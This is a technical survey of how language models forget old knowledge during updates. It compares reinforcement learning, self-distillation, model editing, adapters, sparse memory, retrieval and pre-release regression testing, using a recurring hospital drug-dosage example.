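Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than fine-tuning because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives. For example, a model might give one correct answer with probability 0.5, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and keep the two correct ones in the same ratio, with probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. The KL divergence from the old model, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.51. Fine-tuning on a textbook that always uses the second answer would raise that answer's probability towards 1 and the divergence towards 2.30.

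Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct solution that diverges least from the old model. They then trained Qwen models with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on unrelated tests, while fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks only with large losses on the unrelated tests. They added no penalty for moving away from the old model, so the difference came from the training method itself.

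Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and also learns from wrong ones. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. The two that used the model's current answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. The simpler of the two fine-tunes the model on its own correct answers, collecting new ones as the model changes. In *Retaining by Doing*, fine-tuning on answers collected only once, before training, often caused large losses, so the answers seem to need regular updating.

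In tests on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than fine-tuning did, but that the model learned the new task more slowly. Models still forget during reinforcement learning. According to *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), they stop solving some mathematics and programming problems that they could solve before, and replay reduces the part of this loss that they do not recover.

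Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers, which many businesses lack; they may have only examples written by experts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses on-policy distillation with a copy of the model as the teacher, much as O'Neill and colleagues did. Here the teacher sees an expert's example answer with each question, while the student sees only the question.

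On a test of choosing the right software tool, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of problems without help and 100% with an example in its prompt. The model with the example served as the teacher. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the examples. The teacher could therefore teach the student the task while moving it less far from the original model than direct fine-tuning would.

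The researchers also used Wikipedia articles to teach the model about natural disasters in 2025. The first column below counts only answers that got every detail right. The second covers indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
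| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article supplied with the question | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. How well it works also depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it scored lower than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. That may be why O'Neill and colleagues, who used a model with 4 billion weights, got better results from fine-tuning on varied examples than from self-distillation. The student models also sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from their teachers, although they had not been given a text.

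### Self-distillation over several updates

Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) found that a model could learn three skills in turn by self-distillation without losing the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method, SDPO, which gives the teacher feedback on the student's attempts. The paper reports that, after training on programming problems, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

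That advantage disappeared over a longer series of updates. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. SDPO raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 33% to 56%, compared with 45% for GRPO. By the end of the series, the SDPO model's mathematics accuracy had fallen back to 34%, and its accuracy on tool use was 10%, down from 49% before any training. The GRPO model improved less at first but finished above the original model in every category.

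The way the teacher changes seems to explain part of the problem. In one version, the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student after every step, so it picked up the student's mistakes and taught them back. Performance fell to almost zero after the third task. In a separate experiment on mathematics training alone, Wang and colleagues updated the teacher only every ten steps, by an equivalent amount, and average accuracy across five tests rose from 65% to 72%.

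They also found that SDPO did the most damage to tasks moderately similar to the new one. Performance improved on tasks very similar to the training data, and stayed the same or improved on most very different ones. Training on mathematics reduced accuracy on GPQA, a test of advanced science, from 63% to 59%. The hospital's second blood thinner is a similar case, because it is enough like the first for an update about the first to affect the model's answer about the second, even though the two drugs need different answers.

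Wang and colleagues did not test the method that learns from expert examples, so their results do not contradict its success on three skills. But they suggest that a developer should not rely on self-distillation alone for a long series of updates. A developer also can't be sure of catching the problem by measuring KL divergence during training, because researchers disagree about how well it predicts forgetting.

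### Editing single facts

ROME, an influential model editing method from 2022, first locates the layers that matter most for recalling a fact. It disrupts the model's internal signals and finds out where restoring them brings the right answer back. It then treats a weight matrix in one of those layers as a linear memory. The key is the signal that represents the subject, such as a drug's name, and the program searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer. It writes that value with a modified form of the delta rule:

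new W = old W + error × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction of the keys, so multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the change away from the directions that ordinary text uses most. Suppose ordinary text uses the first direction in the two-drug memory 100 times as strongly as the second. With this multiplication, cutting the updated drug's dose from 10 mg to 5 mg lowers the other drug's dose from 10 mg to 9.99 mg, instead of to 9 mg.

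This works well for one edit, but the small errors add up. A thousand edits that each lowered the other dose by 0.01 mg would bring it to zero. The weights may also grow larger with each edit, and the changed model produces different keys from those the program used to calculate C. NEC Labs America's *Updating What AI Knows Without Breaking What It Already Knows* (2026) reports that most methods in its tests began to degrade after about ten edits. After 1,000 edits, models edited with two recent methods produced repeated letters and stray symbols instead of sentences.

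Later methods try to prevent this in different ways. AlphaEdit restricts each edit to directions that existing knowledge does not use, while NAS limits the growth in the size of the edits. StableEdit, which seems to come from *More Edits, More Stable* by Ma and colleagues (2026), rescales the signals used for editing as the edits accumulate. Yang and colleagues tested all of them on WikiBigEdit:

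| Editing method | After 3,000 facts | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.1 | 25.7 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 89.8 | 84.8 | 59.0 | 41.7 |
| NAS | 83.1 | 77.0 | 44.8 | 27.1 |
| StableEdit | 24.1 | 27.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

After 3,000 facts, AlphaEdit did slightly better than training all the weights with random replay, but after 100,000 it did less than half as well. StableEdit's score rose rather than collapsing, but it never learned much more than a third of the facts. So recent methods have extended the useful range of editing from a few facts to a few thousand, but they can't yet replace ordinary training for large updates.

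Yang and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own and may not have found the best settings for each. UltraEdit, a recent method, scored only 17% after 3,000 facts, compared with 15% for the unmodified model. AlphaEdit's 90% after the same number of facts also looks much better than the early failures NEC found, perhaps because NEC studied long passages of text, while WikiBigEdit contains short facts.

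NEC's alternative, RILKE, changes the model's internal signals as it answers instead of rewriting its existing weights. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) explains that RILKE groups related facts so that one small adapter can serve a whole group. According to NEC Labs America, RILKE stayed accurate over 1,000 edits and preserved general reasoning. A thousand edits would be enough for many product manuals, but the WikiBigEdit test has a hundred times as many facts. The researchers leave the risk of malicious edits to future work.

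### Preparing a model before release

A developer that releases a model for others to fine-tune cannot make them use replay or any other safeguard. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) instead try to make the original model harder to damage. Their method, FRPO, maximises the lowest average reward that any later model within a set KL divergence of the original could get. The developer does not need to know what the later training will be.

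No one can test every possible later model, but the mathematics leads to a simple replacement for the average reward r:

robust reward = −λ × log(average of e^(−r/λ))

A small λ gives bad answers much more influence. For example, one model might always get a reward of 0.8, while another gets a reward of 1 in 85% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.85, but with λ at 0.2 its robust reward is only 0.37, while the first model's is still 0.8. The method ranks the consistent model higher because later training could easily make the other one's rare failures common.

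Sabbaghi and colleagues trained copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on mathematics, using either GRPO or FRPO, and both versions reached 73.0% on a standard test. They then fine-tuned the copies on 25,000 programming examples. The GRPO version fell to 42.3% on mathematics and the FRPO version to 64.5%. Both scored about 62% on programming, so FRPO preserved more of the mathematics while still letting the model learn. FRPO needed no more computation than GRPO.

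FRPO also helped models keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that it preserved safety better than GRPO across 48 combinations of data and training settings on a Mistral model. But the datasets were ordinary, and people who deliberately train a model to comply with harmful requests may change it much more.

The protection has other limits. The mathematics score still fell by 8.5 points, and the researchers used LoRA adapters for the programming stage because training all the weights caused a substantial drop. FRPO also protects only behaviour that the developer can reward, such as refusals and mathematics. Nobody could write a reward for each of the thousands of facts customers rely on.

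### What each method needs

A developer can combine several of these methods, for instance by adding replay to reinforcement learning. Which methods to use depends largely on what data and scores are available.

| Method | Old data | Extra computation | Labels or scores | What it has protected in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Yes, or generated substitutes | Grows with the amount of old data | Correct answers, except for plain text | Old web text, earlier tasks and up to 100,000 facts |
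| Penalties on important weights | A sample, to measure importance | Moderate, with much more memory | Usually a clear start and end for each task | Old web text, but only partly |
| Restricted directions | Old examples, or a record of the directions they use | Low to very high, depending on the method | Usually a clear start and end for each task | Earlier tasks that differ from the new one |
| Reinforcement learning | No | High, because the model writes many answers | A way to score each answer | General abilities, mostly in small models |
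| Self-distillation | No | About 2.5 times that of fine-tuning | An expert example or feedback for each question | General abilities and a few earlier skills, but it can fail over a series of tasks |
| Model editing | Usually a sample of ordinary text | Low for each edit | The subject and new answer for each fact | Earlier edits, up to a few thousand |
| Preparation before release | None during the later update | None compared with GRPO | A reward for the behaviour to protect | Refusals and mathematics during one later round of fine-tuning |

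## Does storing new knowledge outside the shared weights avoid the damage?

Storing new knowledge separately makes an update easier to undo, but it doesn't guarantee that old answers stay the same. After ordinary fine-tuning, a developer can return to a saved checkpoint, but this discards every update made since. With separate storage, the developer can often remove one bad update and keep the rest. While an update is in use, though, it can still change the answers to questions it wasn't meant for.

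### Adapters and routing

A LoRA adapter adds its own output to that of a frozen weight matrix:

output = Wx + BAx

Here x is the signal entering the layer, W is the original matrix, and A and B are the small added matrices. Switching off the adapter removes the term BAx, unless the developer has merged the adapter into W.

An active adapter affects every question, not only those it was trained for. If the hospital's vendor put the new guideline into an adapter, the model could still halve the dose of the second blood thinner. The vendor could add a router, a program that sends questions about the updated drug to the adapter and all others to the original model. But suppose the hospital asks 1,000 questions a week, 50 of them about the updated drug, and the router is right 98% of the time. Each week it would send one question about the updated drug to the original model and 19 other questions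 to the adapter. Neither route is right for a question about both drugs, because the original model lacks the new guideline and the adapter may cause an error about the second drug.

### Sparse memory layers

A memory layer divides knowledge into much smaller parts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million slots, each holding a key and a value. For every token, the layer runs four searches, each of which finds the 32 keys that best match the current signal. It then adds up the values in those slots, counting closer matches more heavily. Because the layer uses only the slots it finds, changing a slot doesn't affect answers that never use it.

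Some slots help with many things, such as grammar, and training those would disturb many answers. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a new fact used, the model still forgot a lot. They therefore scored the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words that distinguish one document from others:

score = share of lookups for the new fact × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

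B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that receives 1% of the lookups but is used in 999 of the ordinary batches scores 0.00001. A slot that receives 0.1% of the lookups but is used in only 9 of those batches scores 0.0046. Training then changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

The model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and was then tested on NaturalQuestions, a set of other factual questions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The first two figures are percentages of a low starting score, since the ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 when training barely changed it.

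The choice of optimiser explains only part of the difference between the methods. The sparse method took plain gradient steps, while the others used AdamW. According to Lin and colleagues, the sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW. With plain steps, full fine-tuning forgot less than it had with AdamW, but it also learned less. One such run scored 0.56 on the new facts and 0.05 on NaturalQuestions, while the sparse method scored above 0.7 on the new facts.

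The scoring formula protects slots that ordinary text uses often, which may leave rare knowledge exposed. Few web pages discuss the second blood thinner's dose for patients with weak kidneys, so the formula could select the slots that store it for updating. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that protecting every old answer may require counting any use of a slot, however rare. The table could also fill up, since a thousand updates of 500 slots each could change up to half of its million slots. Later updates would increasingly have to reuse slots that earlier ones changed.

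Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and reports rapid learning with minimal forgetting. Lin and colleagues tested only factual questions, and it is unclear whether the method would work as well for a skill such as programming, which probably uses many more memory slots.

### Google's sleep framework

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a way for a model to keep adding storage as it learns. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, give the details. Their model contains a chain of blocks that update at different rates, so new material soon overwrites what the fastest blocks hold. Before a fast block changes, the model stops taking input and goes through these steps:

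1. The program calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds an expert, a small set of weights much like a LoRA adapter, to the next, slower block.
3. It trains only this expert, so that the model with the new fast weights gives the same outputs as the model with the old ones.
4. It applies the new fast weights, activates the expert, and clears any experts that the fast block had received earlier.

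The training combines on-policy distillation with a reward for continuing a text as the old version of the model did. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model learns to write training examples that improve its own performance. This stage builds on the SEAL framework.

Step 3 cannot overwrite the slower block's existing weights. But the fast block changes, and its old knowledge survives only to the extent that the new expert reproduces it. The slower blocks also update eventually, so the framework gives a weaker guarantee than an adapter on a frozen model.

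Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model trained on Wikipedia passages could answer questions about them without seeing the passages again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep framework without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
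| Full sleep framework | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming, which produces better training material, rather than from the added experts. In a separate test on competition mathematics, removing the added weights lowered the score only from 79.2% to 78.2%.

The best evidence that the framework reduces forgetting comes from a test with Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the model had not seen in pretraining. When a model learned to translate one and then the other from text in its prompt, it lost most of what it had gained. A version with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as it did when learning each language alone. The main experiments did not check whether unrelated old facts survived, which a business updating a general model would most need to know.

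### Keeping new knowledge in text

Retrieval and written notes don't change any of the model's weights. Deleting the new text restores the old prompts, so the model gives the same probabilities as before, apart from small numerical variations.

The system still has to choose which text to show the model. Many search programs turn the question and each document into lists of numbers and return the documents with the largest overlap, much as the linear memory matches keys. Suppose a question about the second blood thinner has an overlap of 0.80 with that drug's guideline, but 0.83 with the new document about the first drug because that document discusses weak kidneys at length. The search would then return the wrong guideline, and the model could halve the dose even though its weights haven't changed.

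*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that external storage only relocates the stability–plasticity dilemma, and that interference now happens during retrieval and prompt construction. This is true, but interference is easier to diagnose there. A pharmacist can read the retrieved document and see why the answer was wrong, which nobody can do by reading a model's weights.

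*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) isolated the effect of retrieval in a code-repair experiment. An agent worked through 12 rounds of recurring problem types and stored the skills it learned. The experiment kept the stored skills the same and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. That change alone determined whether a skill that helped with one type of problem improved or harmed overall performance.

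Some systems instead rewrite the instructions that the model receives with every question. This avoids a search, but a badly worded instruction can affect every answer.

### Eight methods on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), led by researchers at UC Berkeley, compared eight ways of updating an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. GEPA and ACE change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt after examining the model's mistakes, and ACE adds and removes entries in a playbook. Ordinary fine-tuning (SFT), self-distillation (SDFT), GRPO and SDPO change all the weights. Cartridges trains a small block of numbers that replaces a long text in the prompt, and In-place TTT adjusts some weights temporarily for each input.

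The researchers altered two of these methods. Their SDFT teacher was the model from the previous stage, without the expert example that Shenfeld and colleagues gave their teacher. Their version of SDPO trained on pairs of better and worse answers instead of using a teacher that received feedback on the student's attempts. The results for these two are therefore weak evidence about the original methods.

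| Method | Three skills in turn | Monthly Wikipedia facts | Company filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Finance score rose almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back | Learned the most changes; stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Got worse on later years |
| ACE | Same pattern, but milder | Same pattern, but milder | Better on past years, worse on later ones |
| SFT | At least one skill ended below its starting score | Changed and stable scores moved in opposite directions | Near chance |
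| SDFT | All three ended at or above their starting scores | Stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | About 50% on past years, up to 62% on later ones |
| SDPO | Finance and biology ended higher; tool use stayed near 55–60% | Stable facts fell, but less than with SDFT | Kept its accuracy on later years |
| GRPO | At least one skill ended below its starting score | Changed facts rose by 1.6 points on average without a matching loss of stable facts | Got worse on past and later years |
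| Cartridges | Flat or worse | Little change | About 55–58% throughout |
| In-place TTT | Flat or worse | Little change | 34.5–51.5% |

In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, from 500 examples of each. GEPA's finance score fell severely, although the model's weights never changed. Each task required a different answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a model using a prompt rewritten for biology could fail a finance question on format alone. The comparison carried only the latest prompt forward. A business could keep both prompts, which would restore the finance score if it chose the right one for each question.

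### Changed facts and stable facts

The Wikipedia test most closely resembles refreshing a deployed model. The researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and the first days of December, January and February. Each of the three updates contained 500 changed facts, such as a new entry in São Paulo's list of twin cities. After each update, they tested the model on 50 changed facts and 50 stable ones, such as where the writer Jibra'il Dallal died. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer.

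GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, with 0.18 after the first update and 0.24 after the third. Its optimisation did not include the stable facts, so nothing penalised instructions that harmed performance on them. GRPO did best among the methods that change weights, and its score on changed facts rose by 6.2 points in the second round.

These differences are less reliable than they look. GEPA's drop on stable facts, from 0.32 to 0.26, is a difference of three questions out of 50. The paper also lists the 50 changed facts used for testing separately from the 500 used for training. If the two sets do not overlap, training could hardly have taught the test answers, which might explain why most methods learned so little. GEPA may have had an advantage because it received rewards for changed facts in its validation set.

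The result changed when the researchers removed the many Wikipedia edits that alter only formatting or the order of a list, wrote new questions and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. Scores on stable facts then stayed almost flat under SDFT and SDPO. SFT did not harm the stable facts either, but neither SFT nor SDFT learned the changes. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, where SDPO had started at 0.17. The large drop under self-distillation was therefore probably an artefact of the noisy data, though part of GRPO's advantage remained.

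According to the paper, SDFT fails to learn because it keeps the model close to its earlier outputs. The teacher lacks the new fact, so training the student to match the teacher's answers pulls the student back towards the old fact.

### Noisy data and chains of actions

GRPO did badly when its reward was unreliable. In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Share prices depend on many things besides the report, so GRPO often rewarded a poor reading of the report because the prediction happened to be right. A vendor that trained on users' ratings could have a similar problem, because users sometimes approve wrong answers.

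SDFT's 62% accuracy on later years is the best result in this test, but the evidence for it is weak. The data end in 2020, so the final measurement of later years can cover only the 2020 reports, and the test used 50 reports per year. SDFT got about 31 right, compared with an average of 25 for guessing. The number correct would typically vary by three or four between samples of 50.

In the last test, agents carried out linked actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its rate on three-step chains from 0% to 40.0%, but it succeeded only 6.7% of the time on ten-step chains. Both text and weights can therefore store useful procedures, but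 these results don't show which is better because the models and training material differed.

None of the eight methods compared uses retrieval, which searches a collection of documents. A hospital that replaces one guideline with another would normally use it. The researchers' conclusion that prompts alone are insufficient in most situations and that models need to learn in their weights therefore goes too far for factual updates.

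### Do agents with memory keep their gains?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that keep text from one task to the next, in six fields including programming, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. It scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so remembering how the database works should help. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, which makes some of the agent's memory wrong.

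They ran every system with and without its memory and calculated:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, if a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, the gain is 25%, because the score rose by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. This measure separates learning from the model's general ability.

| Model and type of memory | Gain | Average cost per run |
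|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, whole history in the prompt | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, its own notes | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 (retrieves selected memories) | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4, whole history in the prompt | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE playbook | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4, its own notes | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than ACE and the models' own notes, but Mem0 matched it with the same model at the same cost. The margins of error are wide, at about 6 points for Mem0 and 9 for GPT-5.4's full history. Keeping everything is possible partly because each task has only tens of problems. A hospital assistant that kept every conversation would eventually have more text than its model can read.

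To measure how well knowledge carried over when the conditions changed, the researchers separated the gain on the first problem after a change, which depends on old knowledge, from the gain on later problems, where the system can learn from new feedback. Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes kept the most old knowledge but adapted less well. GPT-5.4 kept almost none, whether it used ACE or the full history, so nearly all its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions. Some systems also held on to early mistakes even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

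Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard ranks the same Sonnet system first, with a gain of 0.241. Claude Code has the same gain but a slightly lower score.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents built on newer models. It gives them 120 professional tasks, each with five linked assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. The main results do not include the same agents with their memory erased, so the failures may reflect difficult assignments as much as poor memory.

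*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents that had kept their files and history from earlier problems with fresh copies of the same agents. Each had about 30 minutes per machine learning problem. After a quarter of that time, the agents with memory led by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Memory therefore saved time but hardly improved the final result. The researchers ran most comparisons only once, although three repeats with GPT-5.6-Sol gave similar results.

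Whether memory helps also depends on how much the tasks have in common. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) is designed to control for this by comparing sequences in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions with sequences in which they may not be able to. Without this control, an agent could seem bad at remembering when it had nothing useful to remember. *ContinualSkillBench* found that working through related tasks in order generally improved performance, but the gains varied a lot between models and subjects.

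### What separate storage leaves unsolved

The table summarises what a developer can undo, and how an old answer can go wrong while the new knowledge is in use.

| Where the new knowledge goes | Can the developer remove one update and keep later ones? | How an old answer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters, one per update | Yes, if later adapters were trained without it | The router picks the wrong adapter |
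| Sparse memory slots | Only if later updates changed other slots | The old answer uses a changed slot |
| Sleep framework | Not easily, since later training builds on it | The new expert copies old knowledge imperfectly |
| Documents | Yes | The search returns a wrong or outdated document |
| An evolving prompt | Sometimes, by deleting the relevant lines | Every question sees the new instructions |

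Models still missed about 9% of questions when the relevant text was in their prompts, both on the invented facts and in Shenfeld and colleagues' test on new disasters. Conflict with trained knowledge might explain some of the errors on the invented facts, but the disasters probably contradicted little that the model had learned. Conflict may therefore be a smaller problem than misreading the text, though the models and tests differed.

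Search errors add to reading errors. If a search finds the right document for 95% of questions and the model answers 91% of those correctly, it will answer about 86% of all questions correctly from the document. The model may answer some of the others correctly from its training, but for a guideline that has just changed, the answer it learned in training will be out of date.

Stores of documents and notes also need maintenance. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that saving new records too freely fills a store with duplicates and contradictions. If the hospital adds the new guideline without deleting the old one, the search may return both. Deleting too much is also risky, since the old guideline may still apply to patients with healthy kidneys.

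Retrieval makes each answer slower and more expensive because the system has to run a search and the model has to read the results. Five passages of 500 tokens would turn a 50-token question into a prompt of 2,550 tokens. Training the guideline into the weights avoids the added delay and expense, which matter more for a busy chatbot than for a doctor who can wait a second.

Retrieval is still the safest choice for facts that change often, because someone can inspect and correct each document without changing anything else the model knows. It is less suited to skills. Lin and colleagues doubt it would work well for reasoning and programming, where it is hard to know which past example to look up. A developer who wants a model to program better will probably still have to change its weights.

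## Can tests before release catch the damage?

Tests before release catch damage well when someone has guessed where it will be. The vendor in the hospital example could have found the wrong dose of the second blood thinner by asking a few questions about that drug, but on its general exam the fault showed up only as a drop of 0.3 points. Developers can guess better by sorting their tests by risk and replaying real conversations. They also need ways to limit the harm from faults they miss, because some are too rare or unexpected for any practical set of tests to catch.

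### A higher score can hide broken answers

Suppose a vendor tests two versions of a model on the same 500 questions. The old version gets 400 right. The new one corrects 40 of the old version's errors but misses 30 questions that the old version got right, so the score rises to 410, a gain of 2 percentage points. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, which here is 30/400, or 7.5%. The forgetting rate is the share of all 500 questions that changed from right to wrong, which is 30/500, or 6%.

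Even the gain is uncertain. The two versions are both right or both wrong on 430 questions, which give no evidence about which version is better. If the update had made no real difference to accuracy, each of the other 70 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and gains and losses would typically differ by about √70, or 8.4. The measured difference is only slightly larger:

z = (40 − 30) / √(40 + 30) = 1.2

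Chance alone would produce a gain at least this large about one time in seven. At the same rates, the vendor would need about 1,350 questions for z to reach 1.96, a common threshold for ruling out chance. It would then have good evidence of an improvement, but the update would also have broken 81 answers.

This calculation is a form of McNemar's test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends for checking whether an optimised version of a model has become less accurate. The test is more sensitive than comparing two separate scores. It takes the questions that exactly one version gets right and flags a problem if the old version is right on clearly more than half of them. In this example the old version is right on only 43% of them, so the update passes. An update that fixed 400 answers and broke 390 would also pass, so a vendor that cares about individual answers needs a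 separate limit on negative flips.

Some flips are noise, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. The vendor can measure this noise by running the old version twice. If 20 correct answers become wrong on the second run, 30 flips after an update are much less alarming.

### Rare failures escape random tests

If a fault affects one query in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that 1,000 randomly chosen test queries will all miss it. The developer needs about 3,000 test queries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A service that answers a million queries a day would give about 1,000 faulty answers daily.

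The number of tests needed for a 95% chance of catching a fault at least once is about 3 divided by the failure rate. A fault that affects one query in 100,000 would need 300,000 tests, each with a known correct answer. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what users ask, and published benchmarks rarely do.

The main reason to divide tests into categories is that a fault that is rare among all queries may be common within one subject. If the updated model gives the wrong dose in half of its answers about the second blood thinner, five questions about that drug have a 97% chance of revealing the fault.

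### Regression suites and release gates

Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for businesses that build software on a hosted model. The business first writes measurable rules for what its software needs from the model. It then builds a regression suite with a separate category for each risk and runs every prompt several times. A release gate compares each category's results with that category's threshold, and any failure triggers a review before the business adopts the new version. For a programming assistant, the thresholds might require that more than 95% of database code passes its tests, all JSON output follows the required format, and no code has security violations.

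Small suites cannot enforce such thresholds reliably. If the JSON category contains 30 independent checks, a model that breaks the format in 2% of its outputs would pass all of them 55% of the time. The gate can also block a good version. With 25 database prompts, a threshold of more than 95% allows only one failure, so a model that writes correct code 97% of the time would fail the gate about one time in six.

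Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and do not know how many runs are enough. They describe examples of broken output from their tests on Claude models, but do not give failure rates or report whether a gate would have blocked any version. The separate categories were still useful, because the problems with JSON did not affect code for databases and logins between models.

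For regulated software, such as systems that run clinical trials, Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, divides the risks into six categories:

| Risk | Main test |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Compare answers with facts that experts have approved |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Ask for things the assistant should refuse, such as a diagnosis |
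| Privacy and security | Plant invented names and record numbers, then try to extract them |
| Bias | Change only a patient's age, sex or ethnicity and compare the answers |
| Instability after a change | Rerun a fixed suite of important tasks and past failures |
| Attacks and misuse | Turn each successful attack into a permanent test |

The fixed suite runs whenever someone changes the model, the prompt, the search method or the main document collection. It checks facts and rules, such as whether an answer contains the right number, because two correct answers rarely have the same wording. Zhou suggests running the full suite when a business switches models, and perhaps only part after a small prompt edit. A partial run saves money, but small edits can also do damage, as Anthropic found with its instruction to keep answers short.

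Zhou developed the framework partly from experience with an assistant in a clinical research platform. Nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations, and it sets no thresholds. It is a sensible checklist, but there is no evidence yet of how many failures it would prevent.

A test suite that checks only whether answers are correct will miss other losses. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models that write Python code. They tested whether the code worked, scanned it for faults such as missing imports, and measured its performance. Replacing GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o mini worsened execution time by up to 80%. Fine-tuning open models on other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%, which looks like interference. Both figures are worst cases from models that are now old, so they are more useful for deciding what to test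 than for estimating the damage an update would do today.

### Testing on real conversations

A test suite covers only the problems its writers thought of, so OpenAI also uses a method called Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answers, and has the candidate model write new ones. OpenAI then searches the new answers for unfamiliar failures and estimates how often each kind of bad behaviour would occur. After release, it can check these estimates against real use.

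*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted whether a category's rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. That figure covers only categories whose rates in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Guessing would have been right about half the time. But large changes are the easiest to predict, and a developer also needs to know how large an increase will be. The method also cannot show how a conversation would have developed with the new model from the start, because the earlier part of each conversation involved the old one.

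The hospital's vendor could do something similar on a small scale. Four weeks of use would include about 160 questions about the second blood thinner. If the hospital let the vendor use them, the new model could answer all 160, and a pharmacist could read only the answers in which the dose had changed.

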